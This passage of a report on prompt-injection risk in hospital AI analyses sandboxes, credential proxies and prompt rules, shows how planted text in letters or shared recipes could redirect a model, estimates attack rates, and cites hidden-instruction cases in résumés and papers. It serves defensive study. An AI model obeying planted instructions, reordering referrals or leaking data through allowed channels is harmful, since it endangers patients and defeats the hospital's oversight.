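Enda and colleagues accept that the model might follow a planted instruction, and they limit what it could then do. The model runs code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can reach the internet and the rest of the hospital network only through a few prepared connections. The model cannot edit the hospital's manuals or see other users' files. A planted instruction could therefore change only the user's own conversation and files, and any shared folders the user can write to. The platform also records which tools the model called.

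The shared folders are probably the weakest point. Users can save a "recipe", a written procedure the model can reuse, and share it with their department, while administrators can share recipes with the whole hospital. Suppose a doctor attaches a letter containing malicious instructions, and the model obeys them by adding a line to her department's recipe for summarising referrals. Her colleagues' later runs could then follow that line, even though none of them opened the letter. The paper does not describe this attack, but the permissions appear to allow it. The hospital could prevent it by blocking changes to shared recipes in any conversation that includes an outside document.

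The team reports no tests with planted instructions, so it is unclear how often the model would follow them. Attacks on Kimi K3, a newer model from the same developer, succeeded in nearly every scenario that Kurakin and colleagues tested, so the hospital should rely more on the sandbox and permissions than on the model. Enda founded and holds shares in the company that helped build the LLENS web application.

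The study measures how much tools help a model, and so what a hospital might lose by removing them. The team wrote 180 questions about hospital documents and ran each one three times. In one setup, software searched the documents once and gave the model the ten best passages. In the other, the model chose what to read and could run code.

| Type of question | One fixed search | Model chooses what to read |
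|---|---|---|
| All questions | 81.3% | 97.2% |
| Looking up one fact | 96.3% | 100% |
| Filtering or counting across documents | 16.7% | 87.8% |

Most of the difference came from questions that required filtering or counting. The comparison probably favours the tools, because the team that ran it also built the tools and did not tune the fixed search. Sorting one referral letter is more like looking up a fact than counting across thousands of documents, so the referral pipeline should lose little without tools.

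LLENS will soon have access to more text. Staff now export data from the record system and attach it themselves, but Enda and colleagues plan to let the model fetch progress notes, laboratory results and prescriptions directly. Text that someone copied into a note years ago could then reach the model without anyone choosing to attach it. The damage this could do depends on whether the connection lets the model change records or only read them. In the planned example, it only reads the record and drafts a summary for a doctor to check.

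### Nine agents at a health technology company

Some organisations cannot close the network because their agents depend on outside services. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine OpenClaw agents at a health technology company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. The agents use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and some also need to reach sites such as GitHub and Slack. The paper does not name the company, but Maiti works for it and is listed as vice-president of trust at Commure.

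The company's planned design has four layers:

1. Isolation: each agent runs in a container, and a program called gVisor intercepts its requests to the operating system. An agent that obeys a harmful command can damage its own container but should not be able to reach other agents or the host computer.
2. Credentials: the agent never holds passwords or access keys. It sends each request to a small separate program, which adds the key and limits the request's size, frequency and destination.
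3. Network: each agent can connect only to the addresses its job requires. A development agent can reach GitHub but not Slack.
4. Prompt: software adds the sender's identity to each message and labels outside text as untrusted. Standing instructions tell the model not to obey text with that label.

The isolation, credential and network layers work even if planted text deceives the model, but they leave gaps. A hijacked agent cannot steal an access key, but it can still use the key through the credential program. It can also send data to any address on its list of allowed addresses, so an agent that is allowed to post on GitHub could post a patient's details there. Isolation adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, which is little compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to answer.

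Maiti calls the prompt layer the most brittle, because it works only if the model follows the prompt's instructions about what to trust. One rule in this layer is that agents should ask the user when in doubt, but nobody is there to answer during a background run.

The paper describes a 90-day deployment, but its dated steps cover only the 36 days from 3 February to 11 March 2026. On 11 March, an AI agent called Tony inspected all nine machines and found four high-severity problems. One machine had 12 credentials in a startup file, and another exposed an Amazon key in the same way. On two machines, any program could read a configuration file that held the agent's credentials. Tony fixed all four problems that day, but four medium-severity problems remained open. Six of the nine machines had no problem above low severity.

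The high-severity findings were all ordinary mistakes with passwords and file permissions, which a hospital can look for before it buys any defence against prompt injection. None involved planted text, so they are not evidence that the four layers stop attacks. The company was still moving to the full design, which Maiti calls the "current migration target". By March, the agents had firewalls, extra logging and the prompt rules, but not the planned containers or credential program.

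Maiti also compares the design with the 11 cases that Shapira and colleagues documented in *Agents of Chaos*, and claims that it gives direct protection in nine. The nine appear to include a case in which two agents helped each other, which needed no defence. More importantly, Maiti matched defences to attacks only in theory and does not report rerunning the attacks against the finished system.

Tony is itself a risk because an attacker who took control of it would gain access to all nine machines. The company keeps a log of Tony's actions that Tony cannot alter. Maiti also suggests using one system to find problems and another to fix them, or replacing the agent with an ordinary scanner. For a job such as checking file permissions, a scanner seems the better choice because it does not follow instructions in the files.

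### Security checks when there is no user

Hospitals that want a general plan can start with the four-layer framework that Goh and colleagues published in October 2026: verify the user and limit the number of requests, screen the input, check that each tool call is within the model's permissions, and require a clinician to approve important actions. The first two layers assume that a person sends a prompt. In the nightly referral pipeline, the only user is a scheduler, which would pass an identity check every night whatever the letters contained.

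When the program runs without a user, the hospital can check the program's identity, the standing prompt and the sender of each letter. The referral program should have its own account, which can read new letters and the relevant record extracts, write the worklist and do nothing else. The program can compare the standing prompt with its signed copy before it starts work.

Identifying the senders is harder. A letter that arrives through an authenticated connection from a known clinic is easier to trace than a fax with the clinic's name at the top. The letter may still be unsafe, because a dishonest employee or a criminal who has broken into the clinic's computers could use the same connection. But if the hospital discovers planted text in one letter, it can call the clinic and find every other letter from the same source.

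Limiting the number of requests from each internet address, as Goh and colleagues suggest, would not help here because the hospital's own program sends all 200 letters to the model. Counting the letters from each clinic would be more useful. If a clinic that normally sends five letters a night sent 60, the program could hold them for a person to read. This would expose a large attack but miss someone who sent one altered letter a week.

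The framework also covers inputs that make a model produce extremely long answers and use up the available computing power. Someone at a chat window would notice the delay, but when letters are processed overnight with nobody watching, one such letter could hold up all the letters behind it and leave the nurse with an incomplete worklist in the morning. The program can prevent this by limiting the length of each answer and the time it spends on each letter.

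Input screening is easier to adapt to these settings. Under the framework's checklist, developers should screen medical notes, imported documents and web content as well as typed prompts. Software could catch white or invisible text by comparing the text extracted from a file with the text visible in an image of the same page.

A fixed list of permitted actions controls the tool calls, but clinician approval needs more planning. The hospital has to name the person who approves each type of action and decide how approval works on public holidays. An unapproved action should wait, and someone should receive an alert if it waits too long.

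Goh and colleagues also recommend repeating adversarial tests as new attacks appear. They present the framework as a concept that still needs validation in real hospitals, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how much protection the checks provide.

### Unapproved tools

Even when a hospital's own system runs without human prompts, staff can still type or upload patient data elsewhere. Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*, reports that in October 2026 Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients that a worker had uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool. Colon (2026), in *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*, identifies the hospital as Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center.

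*Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), a local news report, describes how an employee uploaded a spreadsheet about admissions and treatment between May and September to a public tool. The spreadsheet may have included names, record numbers and medications, but not Social Security numbers. The hospital told the employee to delete the file and the conversation, and asked the tool's company to delete the data.

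Loma Linda University Health (2026) in California disclosed a similar incident. On 25 May, during an approved research study, someone inadvertently uploaded a file of patient information to an external AI platform. The file may have contained record numbers, dates of birth and limited information about orthopaedic care.

Neither case required a jailbreak or an injection. The accounts don't explain why the staff used outside tools, so they are not evidence that restrictions on approved tools caused the uploads. Yeh and colleagues provide some support for that possibility, since restrictions at Duke led staff to develop prompts in personal documents. A hospital that removes a useful input field should therefore find out what staff used it for and whether they have an approved alternative.

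Unapproved AI tools seem to be common, although the best available figure comes from a company with a commercial interest in the subject. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials for Imprivata, a digital security company, in which 72% said that staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. This is a share of officials, not of tools, and the figure does not measure how many of the tools handle patient data. In the same survey, 28% of organisations already had agents in regular use and another 44% were testing them.

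Hospitals can block some uploads of patient data. USA Health, a US health system, stops its computers from sending public AI services anything that looks like such data. Staff may upload patient data only to companies that have signed an agreement required for handling it. The block can't stop an employee from photographing a screen with a personal phone, so USA Health also tells staff that they remain responsible.

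### The meeting that recorded itself

An AI tool running in the background can expose patient data even when nobody at the hospital has set it up. On 23 September 2024, liver specialists at an Ontario hospital met by video to discuss their patients. Otter.ai, an AI note-taking tool that the hospital had not approved, joined the meeting, recorded it without notice, and emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to the people on the invitation. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario describes the case in *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

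The tool belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for the meeting series, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed him. In September 2024 he installed the tool on his own device. It found the old invitation in his calendar and joined the next meeting.

The transcript contained names, diagnoses and treatment details for seven patients. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond.

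The hospital later blocked note-taking tools on its network, updated its training and told staff to check the list of participants before discussing patients. A network block would not have stopped this recording, because the tool ran on a former employee's device. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario recommended that hosts admit each participant from an online waiting room and that the hospital check that departing staff lose all access, including to calendar invitations. The commissioner's office also said that the hospital should have contacted Otter.ai directly.

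The hospital discovered the recording only because the tool emailed everyone about it. If the tool had sent its summary to the doctor alone, the other participants might never have known.

Agents that a hospital approves can also have too much access. Bettelheim quotes an Imprivata executive who suggests giving an agent credentials that work only for one task and a limited time. Imprivata sells access controls, but the suggestion suits the referral pipeline well. The pipeline's account could work only between two and three in the morning, so credentials stolen at noon would be useless.

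### What regulations require

General privacy laws in the US, the EU and the UK require hospitals to assess their security, but do not specifically require them to test a model with planted text. In the US, the HIPAA Security Rule covers electronic health information, and Maiti lists its relevant requirements, including access controls, records of system activity and continuing evaluation. The rule applies to any technology, so it covers AI agents even though it does not mention them. As of March 2026, Maiti knew of no published regulatory guidance on the specific security needs of autonomous agents in healthcare.

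HIPAA also requires an organisation to notify patients within 60 days of an unauthorised disclosure. This rule would apply if planted text made an agent send records to a stranger. An injection that only moved a patient down the referral list would disclose nothing, so the hospital might have no duty under it to tell the patient.

Data protection law in the EU and the UK requires organisations to test their security measures regularly, but it does not prescribe a test for prompt injection. The UK has no general AI law to add such a requirement. The National Health Service has asked suppliers of digital products for a recent penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. A conventional penetration test may not check how the model responds to a letter containing malicious instructions, so a hospital would have to request that check separately.

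The EU's AI Act is more specific, requiring systems it classes as high-risk to be protected against attempts to manipulate their behaviour, including through poisoned training data and deceptive inputs. Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026), who work for a company that promotes its own hospital AI platform, add in *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* that these systems need risk management throughout their working life. They consider most clinical decision-support systems high-risk, but whether a referral sorter qualifies will depend on its exact purpose and on whether it counts as a medical device. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, so a hospital needs to check the date for its own system.

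The Act explicitly requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially. They could do so thoroughly without ever seeing the hospital's standing prompt, its letters or the program that turns the model's answers into a worklist.

Hospitals therefore have to choose much of the testing method themselves, and the available guides focus on typed prompts. *The PIEE Cycle* (Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure developed at the Mayo Clinic. Clinicians plan a test, write adversarial prompts, run them and score the answers, then repeat the process as threats change. The attacks include jailbreaks, false claims of seniority and harmful requests hidden among harmless ones.

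The test procedure from Trabilsy and colleagues covers clinical decisions but excludes purely administrative or operational uses. A hospital that regarded referral sorting as administration might therefore skip the tests, even though a wrong category can delay treatment. It could instead adapt them by putting the same material into referral letters, such as a false claim that a senior professor had already classed the patient as urgent. The procedure also counts harmless material that a model wrongly flags, which matters in a clinic because every false alarm takes up a nurse's time. Trabilsy and colleagues describe the method as conceptual, with validation still under way.

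### An invented risk estimate

A hospital that has tested its pipeline will want to know what the result means for a year of real letters. All figures in this example are invented. Suppose the hospital receives 50,000 referral letters a year, about 200 each working night, and one in 10,000 contains a planted instruction. Before launch, testers try 300 planted instructions, and none changes a patient's category.

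Zero successes in 300 tests does not mean that the attack can never work. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. This is 5% when p is just under 0.01. The hospital can therefore use 1% as an approximate 95% upper bound on the success rate. The expected number of successful attacks per year is then at most:

50,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.01 = 0.05

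That works out to five hostile letters a year and, at most, about one success every 20 years. The calculation is correct if real attacks resemble the tests, but an adaptive attacker has good reason to use attacks that differ from them.

Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 95% of the time against some defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks. At a 95% success rate, five hostile letters a year would produce 4.75 successes on average, instead of 0.05. That rate is close to a worst case for a clinic whose letter writers never see the model's answers, since they can't use those answers to refine their attacks.

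The attacker can also send more hostile letters by reusing a text that works. The table shows how quickly the estimate changes.

| Invented scenario | Hostile letters a year | Success rate | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks resemble the 300 tests | 5 | at most 1% | at most 0.05 |
| The 300 tests repeat only 10 different attacks | 5 | at most 26% | at most 1.3 |
| The attacker adapts the text | 5 | 95% | 4.75 |
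| The attacker adapts the text and reuses it | 50 | 95% | 47.5 |

The second scenario requires only a weak set of tests, not a clever attacker. If the testers wrote 10 instructions and tried each in 30 letters, the results for one instruction would probably be similar in every letter. If they were identical, the hospital would have learned about only 10 attacks, and zero successes in 10 gives an upper bound of about 26% on the success rate.

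The tests also don't measure how often false claims succeed, because they used only instructions. If one of the five hostile letters contained a false blood result instead of an instruction, it could add almost one success a year, about 20 times the hospital's original estimate.

Running 3,000 fixed tests instead of 300 would lower the upper bound to about 0.1%, but only for attacks like those in the tests. The hospital would learn more from testers who know the standing prompt and can revise each attack after it fails. They could report how many of their goals they achieved within, say, 100 attempts.

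The assumed rate of one hostile letter in 10,000 is just as uncertain. No count of planted text in referral letters supports it. The true rate probably depends on who can write to the system and what they gain by deceiving it.

### Hiring, scholarly review and classified networks

In hiring, anyone can give the model text by submitting a résumé, and applicants benefit directly if it ranks them higher. In October 2025, *The New York Times* reported that ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, was finding hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scanned with AI. Some of this text may have been keywords rather than instructions, and the figure counts attempts whether or not they worked. Even so, 10% is 1,000 times the rate in the invented hospital estimate.

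Referral letters probably contain much less planted text than résumés, because patients do not usually write them and a doctor who falsified one would risk her career. Questionnaires and documents that patients submit themselves are more like résumés, so a hospital should not assume that planted text is equally rare throughout the record.

In scholarly review, researchers supply the text that a reviewer may give to a model for help with the assessment. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported finding hidden instructions asking AI tools for favourable reviews in 17 research papers posted online before formal review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The report did not establish whether any of the instructions changed a review, but it does show that some people will plant text in documents that carry their own names.

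Journalists could find those instructions because the papers were public. Referral letters are confidential, so a hospital cannot rely on outsiders to find text planted in them. It would have to search its own files, and hospitals would have to share what they found for anyone to notice the same text at several of them.

On a classified network, far fewer people can add text directly, and they have usually passed security checks. But intelligence analysts have to read foreign documents and intercepted messages, some of them written by adversaries, so they bring this text onto the network despite its isolation.

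Outside material can enter a closed institution on something that a person carries in. In 2010, William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, disclosed that someone had inserted an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East in 2008. The malicious code spread to classified and unclassified systems. It was ordinary malware and did not have to persuade a language model of anything, but a document planted to do so could enter the same way.

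A foreign intelligence service that expected a model to summarise its intercepted messages could plant text in them telling the model to leave one out. A closed network would stop the model from sending secrets back to the service, but an analyst who read only the summary would not know that a message was missing.
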